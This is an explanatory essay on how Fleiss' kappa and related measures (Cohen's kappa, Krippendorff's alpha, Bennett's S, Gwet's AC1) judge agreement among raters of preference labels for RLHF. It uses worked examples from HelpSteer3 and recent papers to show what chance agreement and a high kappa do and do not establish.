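# What Fleiss' kappa shows about human preference labels

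## What are preference labels, and why check whether raters agree?

A preference label is a person's judgment of which of two responses to the same prompt is better. Companies that build large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots, collect tens of thousands of these labels and train their models on them. The people who label are called raters (many papers say annotators), and a prompt with its two responses is called a pair. When several raters label the same pairs, developers usually want to know how much they agreed, and Fleiss' kappa is a common measure of this. It corrects the raters' agreement for the amount expected by chance. A kappa of 0 means the raters agreed no more than expected by chance, and a kappa of 1 means they always agreed.

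Developers draw different conclusions from kappa. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) describes 5,651 pairs, each labelled by three experts from a pool of sixteen, and gives a kappa of 0.428 as a check on the reliability of the labels. *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026) reports 0.71 for three people who labelled 100 comparisons, and takes this as a sign that the labels are "objectively decidable rather than a matter of taste". That is a much stronger conclusion, because labels are reliable if they would come out the same again, but a question is objectively decidable only if it has a right answer.

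### From one pair to a trained model

Developers use preference labels mainly in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method that trains a model to produce more of what raters prefer. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) breaks the method into four steps. People rank responses, and the developer then combines the rankings, trains a second model on them to score responses, and uses those scores to train the language model.

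Few companies let outsiders see all of this. In *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF, Lambert names NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets as the best examples of open preference data with an account of how the developer collected it. The page for *HelpSteer3* shows a real pair of responses. The prompt asks for a JavaScript program that encrypts a line of text by reversing the order of the words, reversing the letters within each word, and then inserting the first letter of each word between each pair of letters. Response 1 does all three, though it inserts the first letter of the *reversed* word. Given "hello", it prints "oololoeoh", but a user who meant the h would expect "ohlhlhehh". Response 2 does the two reversals but leaves out the insertion, so it prints "olleh".

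Three raters compared the responses on a scale from −3 (Response 1 is much better) to 3 (Response 2 is much better). They gave −1, −3 and −2. If they had simply been asked to choose one, all three would have chosen Response 1, making it the majority label (the response that most raters chose). NVIDIA averages the scores instead, which gives −2. According to *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), three to five people label each pair independently. The developers keep the three scores that are closest together, and drop the pair if those three differ by more than two points. The lowest and highest scores here are exactly two points apart, so the pair is kept.

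NVIDIA's *Source code for nemo_rl.data.hf_datasets.helpsteer3*, a script that prepares the data for a variant of RLHF without a separate scoring model, then uses only the sign of the combined score. Here it marks Response 1 as "chosen" and Response 2 as "rejected", and doesn't record that one rater thought Response 1 only slightly better.

In ordinary RLHF the pair goes next to a reward model, a model that learns from preference labels to give any response a score. The usual recipe is the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians have used since 1952 to turn comparisons into scores. If the reward model scores the two responses $r_1$ and $r_2$, the predicted probability that a rater prefers Response 1 is

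$$P(\text{Response 1 preferred}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_1 - r_2)}}$$

If two responses have equal scores, each has a 50% predicted probability of being chosen. A two-point lead raises the higher-scoring response's probability to about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model so that the chosen responses get high predicted probabilities. Training on our pair raises the scores of programs like Response 1 relative to programs like Response 2.

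Developers then use the reward model to train the language model. Wang and colleagues had Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, write four responses to each prompt, scored them with the reward model, and adjusted Llama towards the responses that scored well. With the reward model trained on the English-language labels, Llama's score on MT Bench, a set of 80 test conversations, rose from 8.29 to 9.24. Another AI model, GPT-4 Turbo, judged the test, so the gain doesn't directly measure human preference. Other projects also reuse the labels. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) lists HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 among the sources of the 82,000 pairs used to train its own reward model, so the choices of a few raters can affect models they never saw.

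### Why ask more than one person?

A single rater can misread the prompt, get tired or have unusual taste, and you can't tell from one label whether this has happened. For the encryption pair, all three preference scores favor the same response, but the three pieces of written feedback that NVIDIA also collected on Response 1 disagree about its code. The code is "fully correct" according to one, inserts the wrong letter according to another, and fails to reverse the words and letters according to the third. The third is mistaken, because the code does both.

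Extra labels cost money, and much training data has only one per pair. To imitate typical RLHF data, *ResponseRank* (2025) took MultiPref, a dataset with four labels per pair, and drew one of the four at random. A single label can hide disagreement between raters. *Diverging Preferences* (2024), a study of why raters disagree, found that raters differed over which response was better in 24% of HelpSteer2 examples, even after setting aside cases where nobody had more than a slight preference. With one label per pair, what a model learns from such an example depends on which rater labeled it.

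Once a developer has several labels per pair, agreement is the obvious thing to calculate, because it needs no answer key. The main alternative is to compare raters with "gold" labels, which the developers or some experts must first write themselves. As Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) point out in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, a developer who already had the true answer for every item would not need raters. Agreement can be calculated with little extra work whenever two people have labelled the same items, which probably explains much of its popularity.

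### Reliability, accuracy and validity

Three properties of labels are easy to run together under the word "quality".

Reliability is the degree to which repeating the measurement would give the same labels. Suppose NVIDIA gave the encryption pair to three new raters. If they also chose Response 1, and new raters kept matching old ones across the rest of the dataset, the labels would be reliable. Agreement among the original raters is direct evidence about reliability, since each rater in effect repeats the others' measurement.

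Accuracy is the share of labels that match a correct answer, where one exists. For example, the instructions that Wang and colleagues gave their raters include two responses to a question about who won Euro 2024, the European football championship. Response 1 correctly names Spain but gives the wrong date and city, while Response 2 gives the right date and city but names England. The instructions rank Response 1 higher because the user asked who won. If eight out of ten raters choose Response 1, accuracy on that pair is 80%.

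Validity is the degree to which labels measure the concept that the developer wants them to measure. For the code labels in HelpSteer3, Wang and colleagues told raters to consider comments and coding style as well as whether a program worked. A reward model trained on those labels alone picked the better answer in only 54.8% of the coding comparisons in JudgeBench, a test of telling correct responses from incorrect ones, where chance would give 50%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the labels captured good everyday programming while the test counted only correctness. That explanation is uncertain, since a reward model trained on the older HelpSteer2 preferences got the same score, but it illustrates a possible problem with validity. Labels can measure one concept fairly well and another poorly, however consistently raters give them.

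Harvey and colleagues treat labelling as a form of measurement. They distinguish reliability, which is about whether a measurement can be repeated, from validity, which is about whether it is correct.

### What is a label supposed to record?

Whether a label is right depends on its target, and preference labels can have at least three.

The target may be a fact, such as who won Euro 2024. A rater who picks England is wrong, whatever the other raters pick.

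A preference label may record the rater's own preference. Lambert shows two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, which two AI models wrote from the same prompt, and asks which is better. Two raters can choose different poems and both report their taste accurately. Developers use preferences for cases like this, where, as Lambert puts it, "there is no right answer."

Or the target may be a value the developer wants the model to have, such as honesty. For InstructGPT, an early RLHF model, OpenAI gave raters pages of instructions on ranking responses as helpful, truthful and harmless. A rater given such instructions is supposed to apply the developer's standard, so a label that sincerely reports the rater's own preference can still be wrong.

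A single preference label often combines several criteria. MultiPref asks separately about helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, but HelpSteer3 instructs raters to give one score based first on overall helpfulness, then correctness, then clarity. If two responses tie on everything else, raters may use "a subjective preference" about how complex the language is. Raters also had to justify each score in a sentence or two. Wang and colleagues searched these justifications for keywords and found terms related to correctness in 49.4% and to length or detail in 31.2%. Two raters who both give a −2 may therefore be judging different things, such as factual accuracy and style.

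Coyne divides the cases a little differently, by asking why a developer should listen to raters. Raters may apply the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time for, give evidence about facts or about what a community thinks, or have some authority to decide as representatives of the public. In Coyne's view, agreement measures such as Fleiss' kappa suit raters who apply the designers' judgement or give evidence about facts, because those raters have a standard to converge on. Coyne calls these measures "clearly out of place" for community opinion and for authority, because a representative panel ought to disagree wherever the public does. That may go slightly too far. Low agreement about the goldfish poems would still show a developer that the majority label hides a split, though it would not be a sign of bad labels.

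### How kappa came to preference labels

Kappa was developed long before language models, for other problems. In *Reliability of Content Analysis*, Scott (1955) proposed an index of agreement that corrects for chance agreement, for use in research where people sort texts or survey answers into categories. Jacob Cohen introduced kappa itself in 1960, for two raters who sort the same items.

Psychiatry had an obvious use for kappa. In a study of the period, *Reliability of Psychiatric Diagnoses*, pairs of psychiatrists examined 153 patients independently and agreed on the specific diagnosis in 54% of cases. Where both said they were certain, they agreed in 81%. But a hospital rarely has the same two doctors see every patient. In 1971 the biostatistician Joseph Fleiss published *Measuring nominal scale agreement among many raters*, which extended kappa to any fixed number of raters per subject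 and allowed different subjects to have different raters. Modern preference data also come from many raters who each see only some of the items. More than 6,400 people labelled HelpSteer3, and three to five of them judged each pair of responses.

The measure reached language research in 1996, when Carletta urged computational linguists to adopt it in *Assessing agreement on classification tasks*. They were labeling conversations by hand, marking for instance where the topic changed, and they reported agreement in at least four ways that could not be compared. Raw percentages could also make agreement look better than it was. If two people label items at random, and both use the same one of two categories 95% of the time, they will agree on 90.5% of items. Carletta wanted a common figure so that others could tell whether a result would replicate. Carletta thought that "there are no real experts"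 in such subjective work, and that it mattered more whether newcomers could apply the written instructions consistently. Carletta was also wary of scoring raters against the majority opinion, since this assumes that the majority is always right.

The meaning of agreement had already begun to change before raters were asked for preferences. If each patient has a single correct diagnosis, and one psychiatrist writes "schizophrenia" where another writes "neurosis", at least one of them is wrong, even if nobody can say which. In Carletta's field the standard was a set of instructions, and disagreement meant that the instructions were unclear or that somebody had misapplied them. With preferences there may be no standard outside the rater. Harvey and colleagues accordingly note, in a footnote, that agreement may not be meaningful when the task is to state a preference.

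People still use agreement to check raters, as psychiatrists did when they assumed that there was a fact about the patient and tested whether doctors agreed on it. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, kappa was 0.503 for law and regulation and 0.348 for the arts. If these were diagnoses, the lower kappa would suggest that the arts raters were worse at their job, but they may only have had different tastes, and kappa doesn't distinguish the two explanations. *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* reverses the psychiatrists' reasoning and treats agreement among three people as evidence that there is a fact. But the three followed the same protocol, with four criteria for comparison, and could have agreed for that reason alone.

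## How is Fleiss' kappa computed, and what does it count as chance?

Estimating how often raters would have agreed by chance is harder than counting how often they did agree. For preference labels, the estimate depends partly on what the developer calls the two responses, which the raters don't control.

### The formula

Suppose that $n$ raters label each of $N$ pairs, and let $n_{ij}$ be the number of raters who give pair $i$ the label $j$. If raters must choose one of two responses, there are just two labels, A and B. The agreement on pair $i$ is

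$$P_i = \frac{\sum_j n_{ij}(n_{ij}-1)}{n(n-1)}$$

The denominator counts ordered pairs of different raters, and the numerator counts the pairs in which both raters gave the same label. Three raters form six ordered pairs, because each of the three comparisons is counted twice. If all three raters choose A, every pair matches and $P_i$ is 1. If one chooses A and two choose B, only the two who chose B match, so $P_i$ is 1/3. This is lower than the two-thirds share of raters in the majority because kappa compares raters in pairs and ignores the majority label.

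The average of $P_i$ over all pairs is the observed agreement, $P_o$. For chance agreement, let $p_j$ be the share of all the labels in the dataset that are $j$. Two labels drawn at random are both $j$ with probability $p_j^2$, so the probability that they match is

$$P_e = \sum_j p_j^2$$

and kappa is

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

The top is the agreement the raters reached beyond chance, and the bottom is the most they could have reached. Here is how ten pairs might come out with three raters each:

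| Number of pairs | Votes for A | Votes for B | Matching comparisons | $P_i$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 3 of 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 of 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 of 3 | 1/3 |

The seven unanimous pairs contribute 1 each and the three split pairs contribute 1/3 each, so observed agreement is (7 + 1)/10 = 0.8. A received 12 votes in the unanimous pairs and 3 in the split ones, which makes 15 of the 30 votes, and B received the other 15. Chance agreement is therefore 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5, and kappa is (0.8 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.6. (Ten pairs are far too few for a precise estimate, but the arithmetic is the same for ten thousand.)

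Whenever two labels are equally common, chance agreement is 0.5 and the formula shrinks to

$$\kappa = 2P_o - 1$$

When chance agreement is 50%, an observed agreement of 75% gives a kappa of 0.5, and 90% gives 0.8. You can also calculate the observed agreement from kappa. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* reported a kappa of 0.428 for three experts per pair. If those labels were forced choices that divided evenly between A and B, two experts agreed about 71% of the time, and all three chose the same response in about 57% of pairs, compared with 25% if they had chosen by coin toss.

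### The same votes under different names

Psychiatrists use "schizophrenia" to mean the same thing for every patient, but "A" refers to a different response in each pair, such as an answer about tax in one and a poem in another. The developer could swap the two names in any pair without changing which response anyone chose. Observed agreement would stay the same, but the label shares could change, which would change chance agreement and kappa.

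Suppose a developer compares two systems, X and Y, on 100 pairs of responses with two raters each. Both raters choose X's response in 85 pairs, both choose Y's in 5, and they split on the other 10, so they agree on 90% of pairs. The developer tossed a coin for each pair to decide which system's response went on the left of the screen. If the developer records the votes as "left" and "right", each label gets about half the votes, so chance agreement is about 0.5 and kappa is about 0.80. If the developer records the same votes as "X" and "Y", X has 180 of the 200. Chance agreement rises to 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, and kappa falls to (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.44.

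(The developer has to toss the coin once per pair. If the software shuffles the responses afresh for each rater, "left" can mean X for one rater and Y for another, and somebody has to translate the labels into common names before comparing them.)

I don't think either way of recording the votes is wrong, but they suit different questions.

 

Recording by position tests whether two raters tend to choose the same response. Recording by system tests whether they agree on *which* pairs are the exceptions to X's general superiority. A formula from Artstein and Poesio, in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, makes this visible. Let $\delta$ be the share of pairs in which both raters give the rare label, and $\varepsilon$ half the share on which they disagree. If both raters use the rare label equally often, then

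$$\kappa = \frac{\delta}{\delta+\varepsilon} - \frac{\varepsilon}{1-(\delta+\varepsilon)}$$

Here both $\delta$ and $\varepsilon$ are 0.05, which gives 0.50 − 0.06 = 0.44. The 0.50 means that when one rater chooses Y, the other also chooses Y only half the time. That is a warning for a developer who wants to know which prompts Y handles better, though the 0.80 is more useful for judging whether a new rater would usually choose the same response.

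To calculate a meaningful kappa, you need the individual votes and names for the responses that don't depend on which one won. The labels "chosen" and "rejected" do depend on it. Suppose you go back to the ten pairs and record each vote by whether it went to the winner. Now 27 of the 30 votes have the same label, chance agreement is 0.82, and observed agreement is 0.80, so kappa is −0.11. Three raters who were unanimous on seven of the ten pairs appear to agree less often than they would by chance. If you record every label as "chosen", observed and chance agreement are both 1, and kappa is 0/0, which is undefined.

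Chance agreement on two-way labels is lowest when the labels divide evenly, so $2P_o - 1$ is also the upper limit on Fleiss' kappa, however the responses are named. If a study reports 90% agreement on forced choices, the upper limit is 0.80. If its kappa is 0.44, the gap between 0.44 and 0.80 comes entirely from uneven label shares.

### Ties and degrees of preference

Some developers let raters call the two responses equally good. This third label lowers chance agreement, because random labels have more ways to differ. If A and B each get 40% of the labels and "tie" gets 20%, chance agreement is 0.16 + 0.16 + 0.04 = 0.36, and an observed agreement of 70% gives a kappa of 0.53. If raters must choose A or B and the labels divide evenly, chance agreement is 0.50, and the same 70% gives a kappa of 0.40.

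Adding a tie button won't necessarily raise kappa, since it may also change how often raters agree. Two raters who lean slightly towards A would both choose A if forced to pick a side, but with a tie button, one might choose A and the other a tie.

Fleiss' kappa also treats every mismatch as equally serious, so "A" against "tie" counts as much as "A" against "B". For the encryption pair's scores of −1, −3 and −2, $P_i$ is 0 if you treat each score as a separate label, because no two match, but 1 if you keep only the direction.

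Krippendorff's alpha, a measure from research on the content of texts, can give partial credit. It divides the raters' actual disagreement, $D_o$, by the amount that chance would produce, $D_e$, and subtracts the result from 1:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

The developer decides how serious each kind of mismatch is. If "A" against "B" counts as 1 and a tie against either counts as 0.5, the expected disagreement in a large dataset with the 40/40/20 shares is 0.48. When raters disagree 30% of the time, alpha is 0.69 if every disagreement involves a tie and 0.38 if every disagreement is A against B. Fleiss' kappa is 0.53 in both cases.

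Alpha also requires somebody to choose the distances between labels, such as whether a tie counts as half a mismatch or a quarter. Artstein and Poesio warn that different distances give different alphas for the same labels, which makes the values harder to interpret.

### High agreement, low kappa

In 1990 Feinstein and Cicchetti published a pair of papers titled "High agreement but low kappa". *Large-Sample Variance of Fleiss Generalized Kappa* (Gwet, 2020) summarises their point that kappa can be unduly low when raters agree almost perfectly. This happens because chance agreement is high when one label is very common, which leaves little room for agreement beyond chance. The same effect explains the difference between 0.80 and 0.44 above.

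Di Eugenio and Glass (2004) show in *The Kappa Statistic* how large the effect can be. They imagine two people who label 100 uses of the word "Okay" as either accepting a proposal or only acknowledging it. In one version, the two labels are equally common, the labellers agree on 90 uses, and kappa is 0.80. In the other, they also agree on 90 uses, but all 90 are acceptances. Each labeller marks a different five of the remaining uses as acknowledgements, and kappa is about −0.05. Di Eugenio and Glass would like to conclude that the labellers substantially agree in both versions, and think kappa's behavior conflicts with using it to judge a labelling scheme.

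Artstein and Poesio defend the low value. They argue that reliability requires the ability to tell categories apart, and that two people who marked almost everything as an acceptance without listening could also reach 90% agreement. Coders show this ability by agreeing on the rare label, and in Di Eugenio and Glass's second version they never agree on it.

*Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (Franzone, Noël and colleagues, 2026) provides a real example, though its raters were four AI models and they labelled single responses rather than pairs. They labelled 2,400 responses to questions about criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria. For the 1,139 responses that attempted an answer, one label recorded faithfulness, meaning whether the legal passages supplied with the question supported the response. The raters could choose "fully supported", "partially supported",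 "unsupported" or "contradicted".

| Label | Observed agreement | Chance agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 84.3% | 74.7% | 0.379 |
| Correctness | 94.2% | 74.7% | 0.771 |
| Completeness | 91.5% | 69.4% | 0.722 |

Franzone and colleagues attribute the low kappa for faithfulness to the 86% of responses labeled "fully supported". They are partly right, because that label alone contributes about 0.86² = 74% to chance agreement. But correctness had the same chance agreement, 74.7%, and a kappa twice as high. The judges disagreed on 15.7% of comparisons for faithfulness, which is most of the 25.3 percentage points between chance and perfect agreement. For correctness they disagreed on 5.8%, less than a quarter of those points. The uneven labels magnified the effect of disagreement on kappa, but the judges also disagreed nearly three times as often about faithfulness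 as about correctness.

Franzone and colleagues turned the labels into preference pairs with a fixed rule that compared two responses first on whether they answered or declined, then on faithfulness, correctness and completeness, in that order. When they rebuilt the pairs from the other judges' labels, 91.7% of the 1,220 pairs kept the same winner, which they take as evidence that the pairs are robust. However, 957 of those pairs were decided by whether the model answered or declined, which the judges almost never disputed, and 99.8% of these kept their winner. The published counts therefore imply that only about 62% of the other 263 did. Only 15 pairs reversed, so most of the others that lost their winner presumably became ties. For the pairs that depended on finer judgments, the low kappa was a better warning of this instability than the 84.3% agreement.

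### Other ways to count chance

Several rival measures use the same formula as Fleiss' kappa, or nearly the same, but calculate chance agreement differently.

Cohen's kappa, for two fixed raters, uses each rater's own label shares. It isn't simply the two-rater case of Fleiss' kappa, which for two raters becomes Scott's older index. The difference matters when raters have different habits. In another example from Di Eugenio and Glass, one labeller uses a label for 75 items out of 100, the other uses it for 40, and they agree on 65 items. Cohen's chance agreement is 0.75 × 0.40 + 0.25 × 0.60 = 0.45, and Cohen's kappa is 0.36. Fleiss pools the shares, which gives a chance agreement of 0.51 and a kappa of 0.28. (Di Eugenio and Glass print 0.418 and 0.27, but their counts don't produce those values.)

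So Cohen's kappa partly discounts disagreement that comes from raters' different habits. Artstein and Poesio compare this to asking an optimist and a pessimist which stocks to buy. Their advice is hard to reproduce because they often disagree, but you have more reason to trust it when they agree. Artstein and Poesio conclude that pooled shares are better for measuring reliability, because a developer usually wants to know what would happen with other raters. Di Eugenio and Glass prefer Cohen's kappa when the same few people label everything, but recommend reporting both measures, along with $2P_o - 1$. Cohen's kappa is rarely an option for preference data from hundreds of raters who each see a few pairs, because it requires the same raters throughout.

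Bennett's S, which dates from 1954, ignores the label shares and sets chance agreement at $1/k$, where $k$ is the number of possible labels. On two-way choices, S is always $2P_o - 1$, however the developer names the responses. This is useful when the names are arbitrary, though assigning screen positions by coin toss gives Fleiss' kappa about the same value. But Scott noticed in 1955 that adding labels nobody uses can raise S. If raters agree on 90% of pairs and never press the tie button, including that button as a third label raises S from 0.80 to 0.85 but leaves Fleiss' kappa unchanged.

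Krippendorff's alpha uses pooled shares, as Fleiss' kappa does. When all mismatches count equally, the two differ only by alpha's correction for small samples, which raises the value for the ten pairs from 0.60 to 0.61. Alpha also allows the number of raters to vary between pairs, whereas Fleiss assumed the same number for every item. For two raters, alpha closely matches Scott's index, as Artstein and Poesio's derivation shows. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to choosing agreement measures, incorrectly equates two-rater alpha with Cohen's kappa.

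The measure that departs furthest from kappa is AC1, which Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, proposed as a remedy for the paradox. For two labels, one with share $p$, its chance agreement is

$$P_e = 2p(1-p)$$

Gwet's chance agreement is the probability that two randomly drawn labels *differ*. It equals Fleiss' value at $p$ = 0.5, where random labels are as likely to differ as to match. As one label's share approaches 1, Fleiss' chance agreement rises towards 1 and Gwet's falls towards 0.

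The table shows all five measures at 90% observed agreement in a large dataset. Cohen's kappa is computed assuming that both raters give each label to the same share of items.

| Measure | Source of chance agreement | Labels 50/50 | Labels 90/10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fleiss' kappa | Pooled label shares | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| Cohen's kappa | Each rater's own shares | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Pooled shares, corrected for sample size | 0.80 | 0.44 |
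| Bennett's S | Number of possible labels | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Gwet's AC1 | Estimated amount of guessing | 0.80 | 0.88 |

*Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* reports the same pattern. The measures it compares give similar values on balanced tables, but on heavily skewed ones kappa can turn negative while AC1 stays close to observed agreement. The measures can differ even more when there are more than two labels. For the faithfulness labels in the legal study, Fleiss' kappa was 0.379, but S and AC1 work out to 0.79 and 0.83 from the published agreement figures. A developer who chose the measure after seeing the results could make those labels look poor or excellent.

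### What does "chance" mean when nobody is guessing?

Chance agreement is the agreement you would expect if the raters' overall label shares stayed the same but the labels had no connection to the pairs. If you wrote each of the 30 votes from the ten pairs on a card, shuffled the cards, and dealt three to each pair, two cards on the same pair would match about half the time. A chance agreement of 0.5 therefore doesn't mean that half the matches were lucky or that any rater guessed.

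You can't tell from the votes whether anybody guessed. Suppose that one response was clearly better in six of the ten pairs, and that each rater tossed a coin for the other four. Three coins land the same way a quarter of the time, so you would expect seven unanimous pairs and three split ones, which is what the table shows. But you would expect about the same counts if nobody guessed and, in each pair, 89% of people sincerely preferred one response.

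Gwet objects that Fleiss and Cohen calculate chance as if every label might be a guess. In Gwet's model, a rater either knows the right label or picks one at random, and only the random picks can produce chance agreement. Gwet estimates the amount of guessing from the label shares. If one label has a 90% share, raters can't have guessed much, because random guesses would have evened out the shares. Gwet estimates the probability of a guess as $4p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share of one label, which gives 0.36 here. Gwet also assumes that half of the guesses lead to agreement, so chance agreement is 0.18.

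Gwet tested this in a simulation with two raters and a trait that 95% of people had. Each rater guessed 5% of the time and was otherwise right. On average, Scott's index came out 33% to 40% below the true value as Gwet defined it, and AC1 was less than 1% off. The simulated raters guessed by tossing a fair coin, which is also an assumption behind AC1, so the result is good evidence for AC1 if real raters behave as the simulated ones did.

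Suppose two raters compare systems X and Y, and each chooses X 95% of the time without reading the responses. They agree on 90.5% of pairs. If the developer records votes by system, Fleiss' kappa is 0, which seems right for raters who never looked, while AC1 is 0.90. Now suppose X's response really is better in every pair, and two careful raters each miss this 5% of the time, at random. Their agreement and label shares are the same as before, so Fleiss' kappa is still 0 and AC1 is still 0.90, but here a kappa of 0 seems clearly wrong. No measure that uses only the votes can get both cases right, because both produce the same pattern of votes.

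Zhao, Liu and Deng (2012), in *Assumptions behind Intercoder Reliability Indices*, reviewed 22 measures of agreement. The argument over the measures' assumptions has continued since, partly because researchers disagree about what "reliability" means. *Do not force agreement* (2016) argues that reliability is the degree of agreement between raters and that Krippendorff redefined it arbitrarily. Under that definition, a kappa near 0 seems wrong when raters agree 90% of the time, but it can be correct if reliability is the ability to tell items apart, as Artstein and Poesio hold.

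Developers can mostly avoid this dispute when raters must choose between two responses. If developers randomize which response appears on the left and record votes by position, the labels will usually divide about evenly between left and right, and all five measures will nearly coincide. An uneven division would suggest that raters favored one side of the screen. But raters who all favor the longer or more confidently worded response will still divide their votes evenly between the two sides, and their agreement will count in full as agreement beyond chance.

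## What does a high kappa establish about the labels?

A high kappa is good evidence that preference labels are repeatable. If a developer gave the same pairs and instructions to new raters from the same panel, those raters would usually choose the same responses. To estimate how often, you need a statistical model of how raters vote.

### Preference shares

Kraemer (1979), in *Ramifications of a Population Model for κ as a Coefficient of Reliability*, modeled medical diagnosis by giving each patient a fixed probability of receiving a positive diagnosis from a randomly chosen doctor. For a pair of responses, the equivalent is the preference share, the proportion of the rater population that would choose Response A.

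Let $s_i$ be the preference share of pair $i$. Two raters drawn at random disagree about the pair with probability $2s_i(1-s_i)$. If $P$ is the average share over all pairs, chance disagreement is $2P(1-P)$. Kappa is 1 minus the ratio of average disagreement to chance disagreement, which simplifies to

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{Var}(s_i)}{P(1-P)}$$

So kappa is high when most raters favor A in some pairs and most favor B in others, and it is 0 when every pair has the same share. If the developer tosses a coin to decide which response to call A, $P$ will be about 1/2, and the formula becomes

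$$\kappa = \text{average of } (2s_i - 1)^2$$

The quantity $2s_i - 1$ is the share of the rater population that would choose A minus the share that would choose B. If 90% would choose A and 10% would choose B, the difference is 0.8, and the pair contributes $0.8^2 = 0.64$ to the average.

| How the rater population splits | Probability that two raters agree | Contribution to kappa |
|---|---|---|
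| 100–0 | 100% | 1.00 |
| 90–10 | 82% | 0.64 |
| 75–25 | 62.5% | 0.25 |
| 60–40 | 52% | 0.04 |
| 50–50 | 50% | 0.00 |

Very different datasets can have the same kappa. Kappa is 0.60 if every pair splits 89–11, and also if raters are unanimous on 60% of pairs and evenly divided on the other 40%. As the ten pairs in the earlier example showed, three votes per pair can't distinguish these datasets. Five would help, because you would expect 3–2 votes on about 10% of pairs in the first dataset and 25% in the second. Kraemer warns that it may be hard in practice to get enough independent judgments of each item to distinguish cases like these.

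Kraemer describes kappa as a measure of how sensitive the observations are to differences that exist between subjects. A low value can mean that the raters missed the differences or that there were few to find. By Kraemer's formula, a diagnostic test that is right for 95% of people with a disease and 95% of people without it has a kappa of 0.81 if half the population has the disease, but only 0.45 if 5% do.

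The choice of pairs similarly affects agreement on preference labels, because equally careful raters agree less about responses that are close in quality. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, the developers generated several research reports for each query and kept the two best for the experts to compare, because they expected a model to learn little from obviously unequal pairs. The kappa of 0.428 therefore partly reflects how hard the comparisons were.

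Forced choices also lose information, because they record only which response a rater prefers. If each rater has an underlying score for how much better A is than B, and two raters' scores correlate at 0.70, Kraemer's calculation gives a kappa of at most 0.49 for their choices.

### What new raters would choose

Kraemer also shows that a second rater's probability of choosing A is higher by exactly kappa if the first rater chose A than if the first chose B. If the labels are evenly divided and kappa is 0.60, the second rater chooses A 80% of the time when the first chose A and 20% of the time when the first chose B. When kappa is 0, knowing one rater's choice doesn't help you predict another's.

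A high kappa limits how many of the labels can be random. Coin tosses reduce kappa least when they all fall on the same pairs and the raters are unanimous about every other pair. Even then, if the labels divide evenly between the two options, the share of random labels can't be more than $1-\kappa$. So a kappa of 0.60 means that at most 40% of the labels are random, which rules out a dataset that is mostly noise. A kappa of 0.428 doesn't quite rule that out, since up to 57% of the labels could be random.

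These conclusions depend on some assumptions, the most important being that raters label independently. Suppose the true kappa is 0.40, but one rater copies the other in 30% of comparisons. The calculated kappa will be 0.58, and new raters who work alone will not agree that often.

Raters can be independent in this sense even if they share tastes or habits. A shared habit of choosing the longer response, for example, is already reflected in the preference share, and a new draw from the same panel will reproduce it.

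The model also assumes that the raters of each pair are a random draw from the panel, and that the pairs are a random sample of those the developer cares about. Real projects depart from this. The experts who compared research reports could flag a pair as outside their expertise, and the developers then reassigned it, so the agreement is between experts who felt able to judge the topic. The developers also reviewed any batch with a kappa below 0.4 and sent pairs that failed an audit to new raters. If they calculated the final kappa after these steps, it covers only labels that had already passed a check on agreement, and new raters might agree less without the same review.

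### One rater or several

Kappa describes the reliability of one rater's label, but developers often train on a combination of several. In Kraemer's model, the correlation between the average votes of two separate groups of $k$ raters is

$$\kappa_k = \frac{k\kappa}{1+(k-1)\kappa}$$

This is the Spearman–Brown formula, which psychologists have used since 1910 to predict how much lengthening a test improves its reliability. If one rater's kappa is 0.60, the average of three votes has a reliability of 1.8/2.2 = 0.82. The formula works because the differences between the preference shares don't depend on who votes, while the random part of the average shrinks as more people vote.

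In *k-Rater Reliability*, Wong and Paritosh (2022) argue that anyone who uses combined labels should report the reliability of the combination. They tested this on WordSim-353, a set of 353 word pairs that people score from 1 to 10 for similarity of meaning. Researchers normally average 13 scores per pair, so Wong and Paritosh collected two new sets of 13 scores for every pair and compared them. Reliability, measured with Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.574 for single scores and 0.940 for averages of 13. The Spearman–Brown formula predicted this improvement closely, even from only two scores per pair.

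WordSim-353 uses averages of a rating scale, whereas preference datasets often keep only the majority label. Wong and Paritosh know of no established coefficient for the reliability of majority votes on two-way labels, and Spearman–Brown can't simply be used instead. Suppose again that one rater's kappa is 0.60. If raters split 89–11 on every pair, the majority labels of two separate groups of three raters will match on 93% of pairs, giving a kappa of 0.86. If raters are unanimous on 60% of pairs and evenly divided on the rest, the two majority labels will match on only 80% of pairs, and kappa stays at 0.60. Extra votes can correct the occasional mistakes in the first case, but they can't settle the evenly divided pairs in the second.

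For evenly divided labels and three raters, Kraemer's model limits the kappa of the majority label to the range between $\kappa$ and $\kappa(3-\kappa)^2/4$:

| Kappa for one rater | Reliability of the average of three votes | Possible kappa for the majority of three |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.20 to 0.39 |
| 0.428 | 0.69 | 0.43 to 0.71 |
| 0.60 | 0.82 | 0.60 to 0.86 |
| 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.80 to 0.97 |

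A reliable average also doesn't imply a consensus. If 60% of people prefer one of two poems, a thousand votes will measure that share precisely, but 40% of people will still prefer the other poem. Wong and Paritosh recommend reporting the reliability of single raters as well as that of the combined ratings, because the single-rater figure describes the labelling process and the combined figure describes the data people use.

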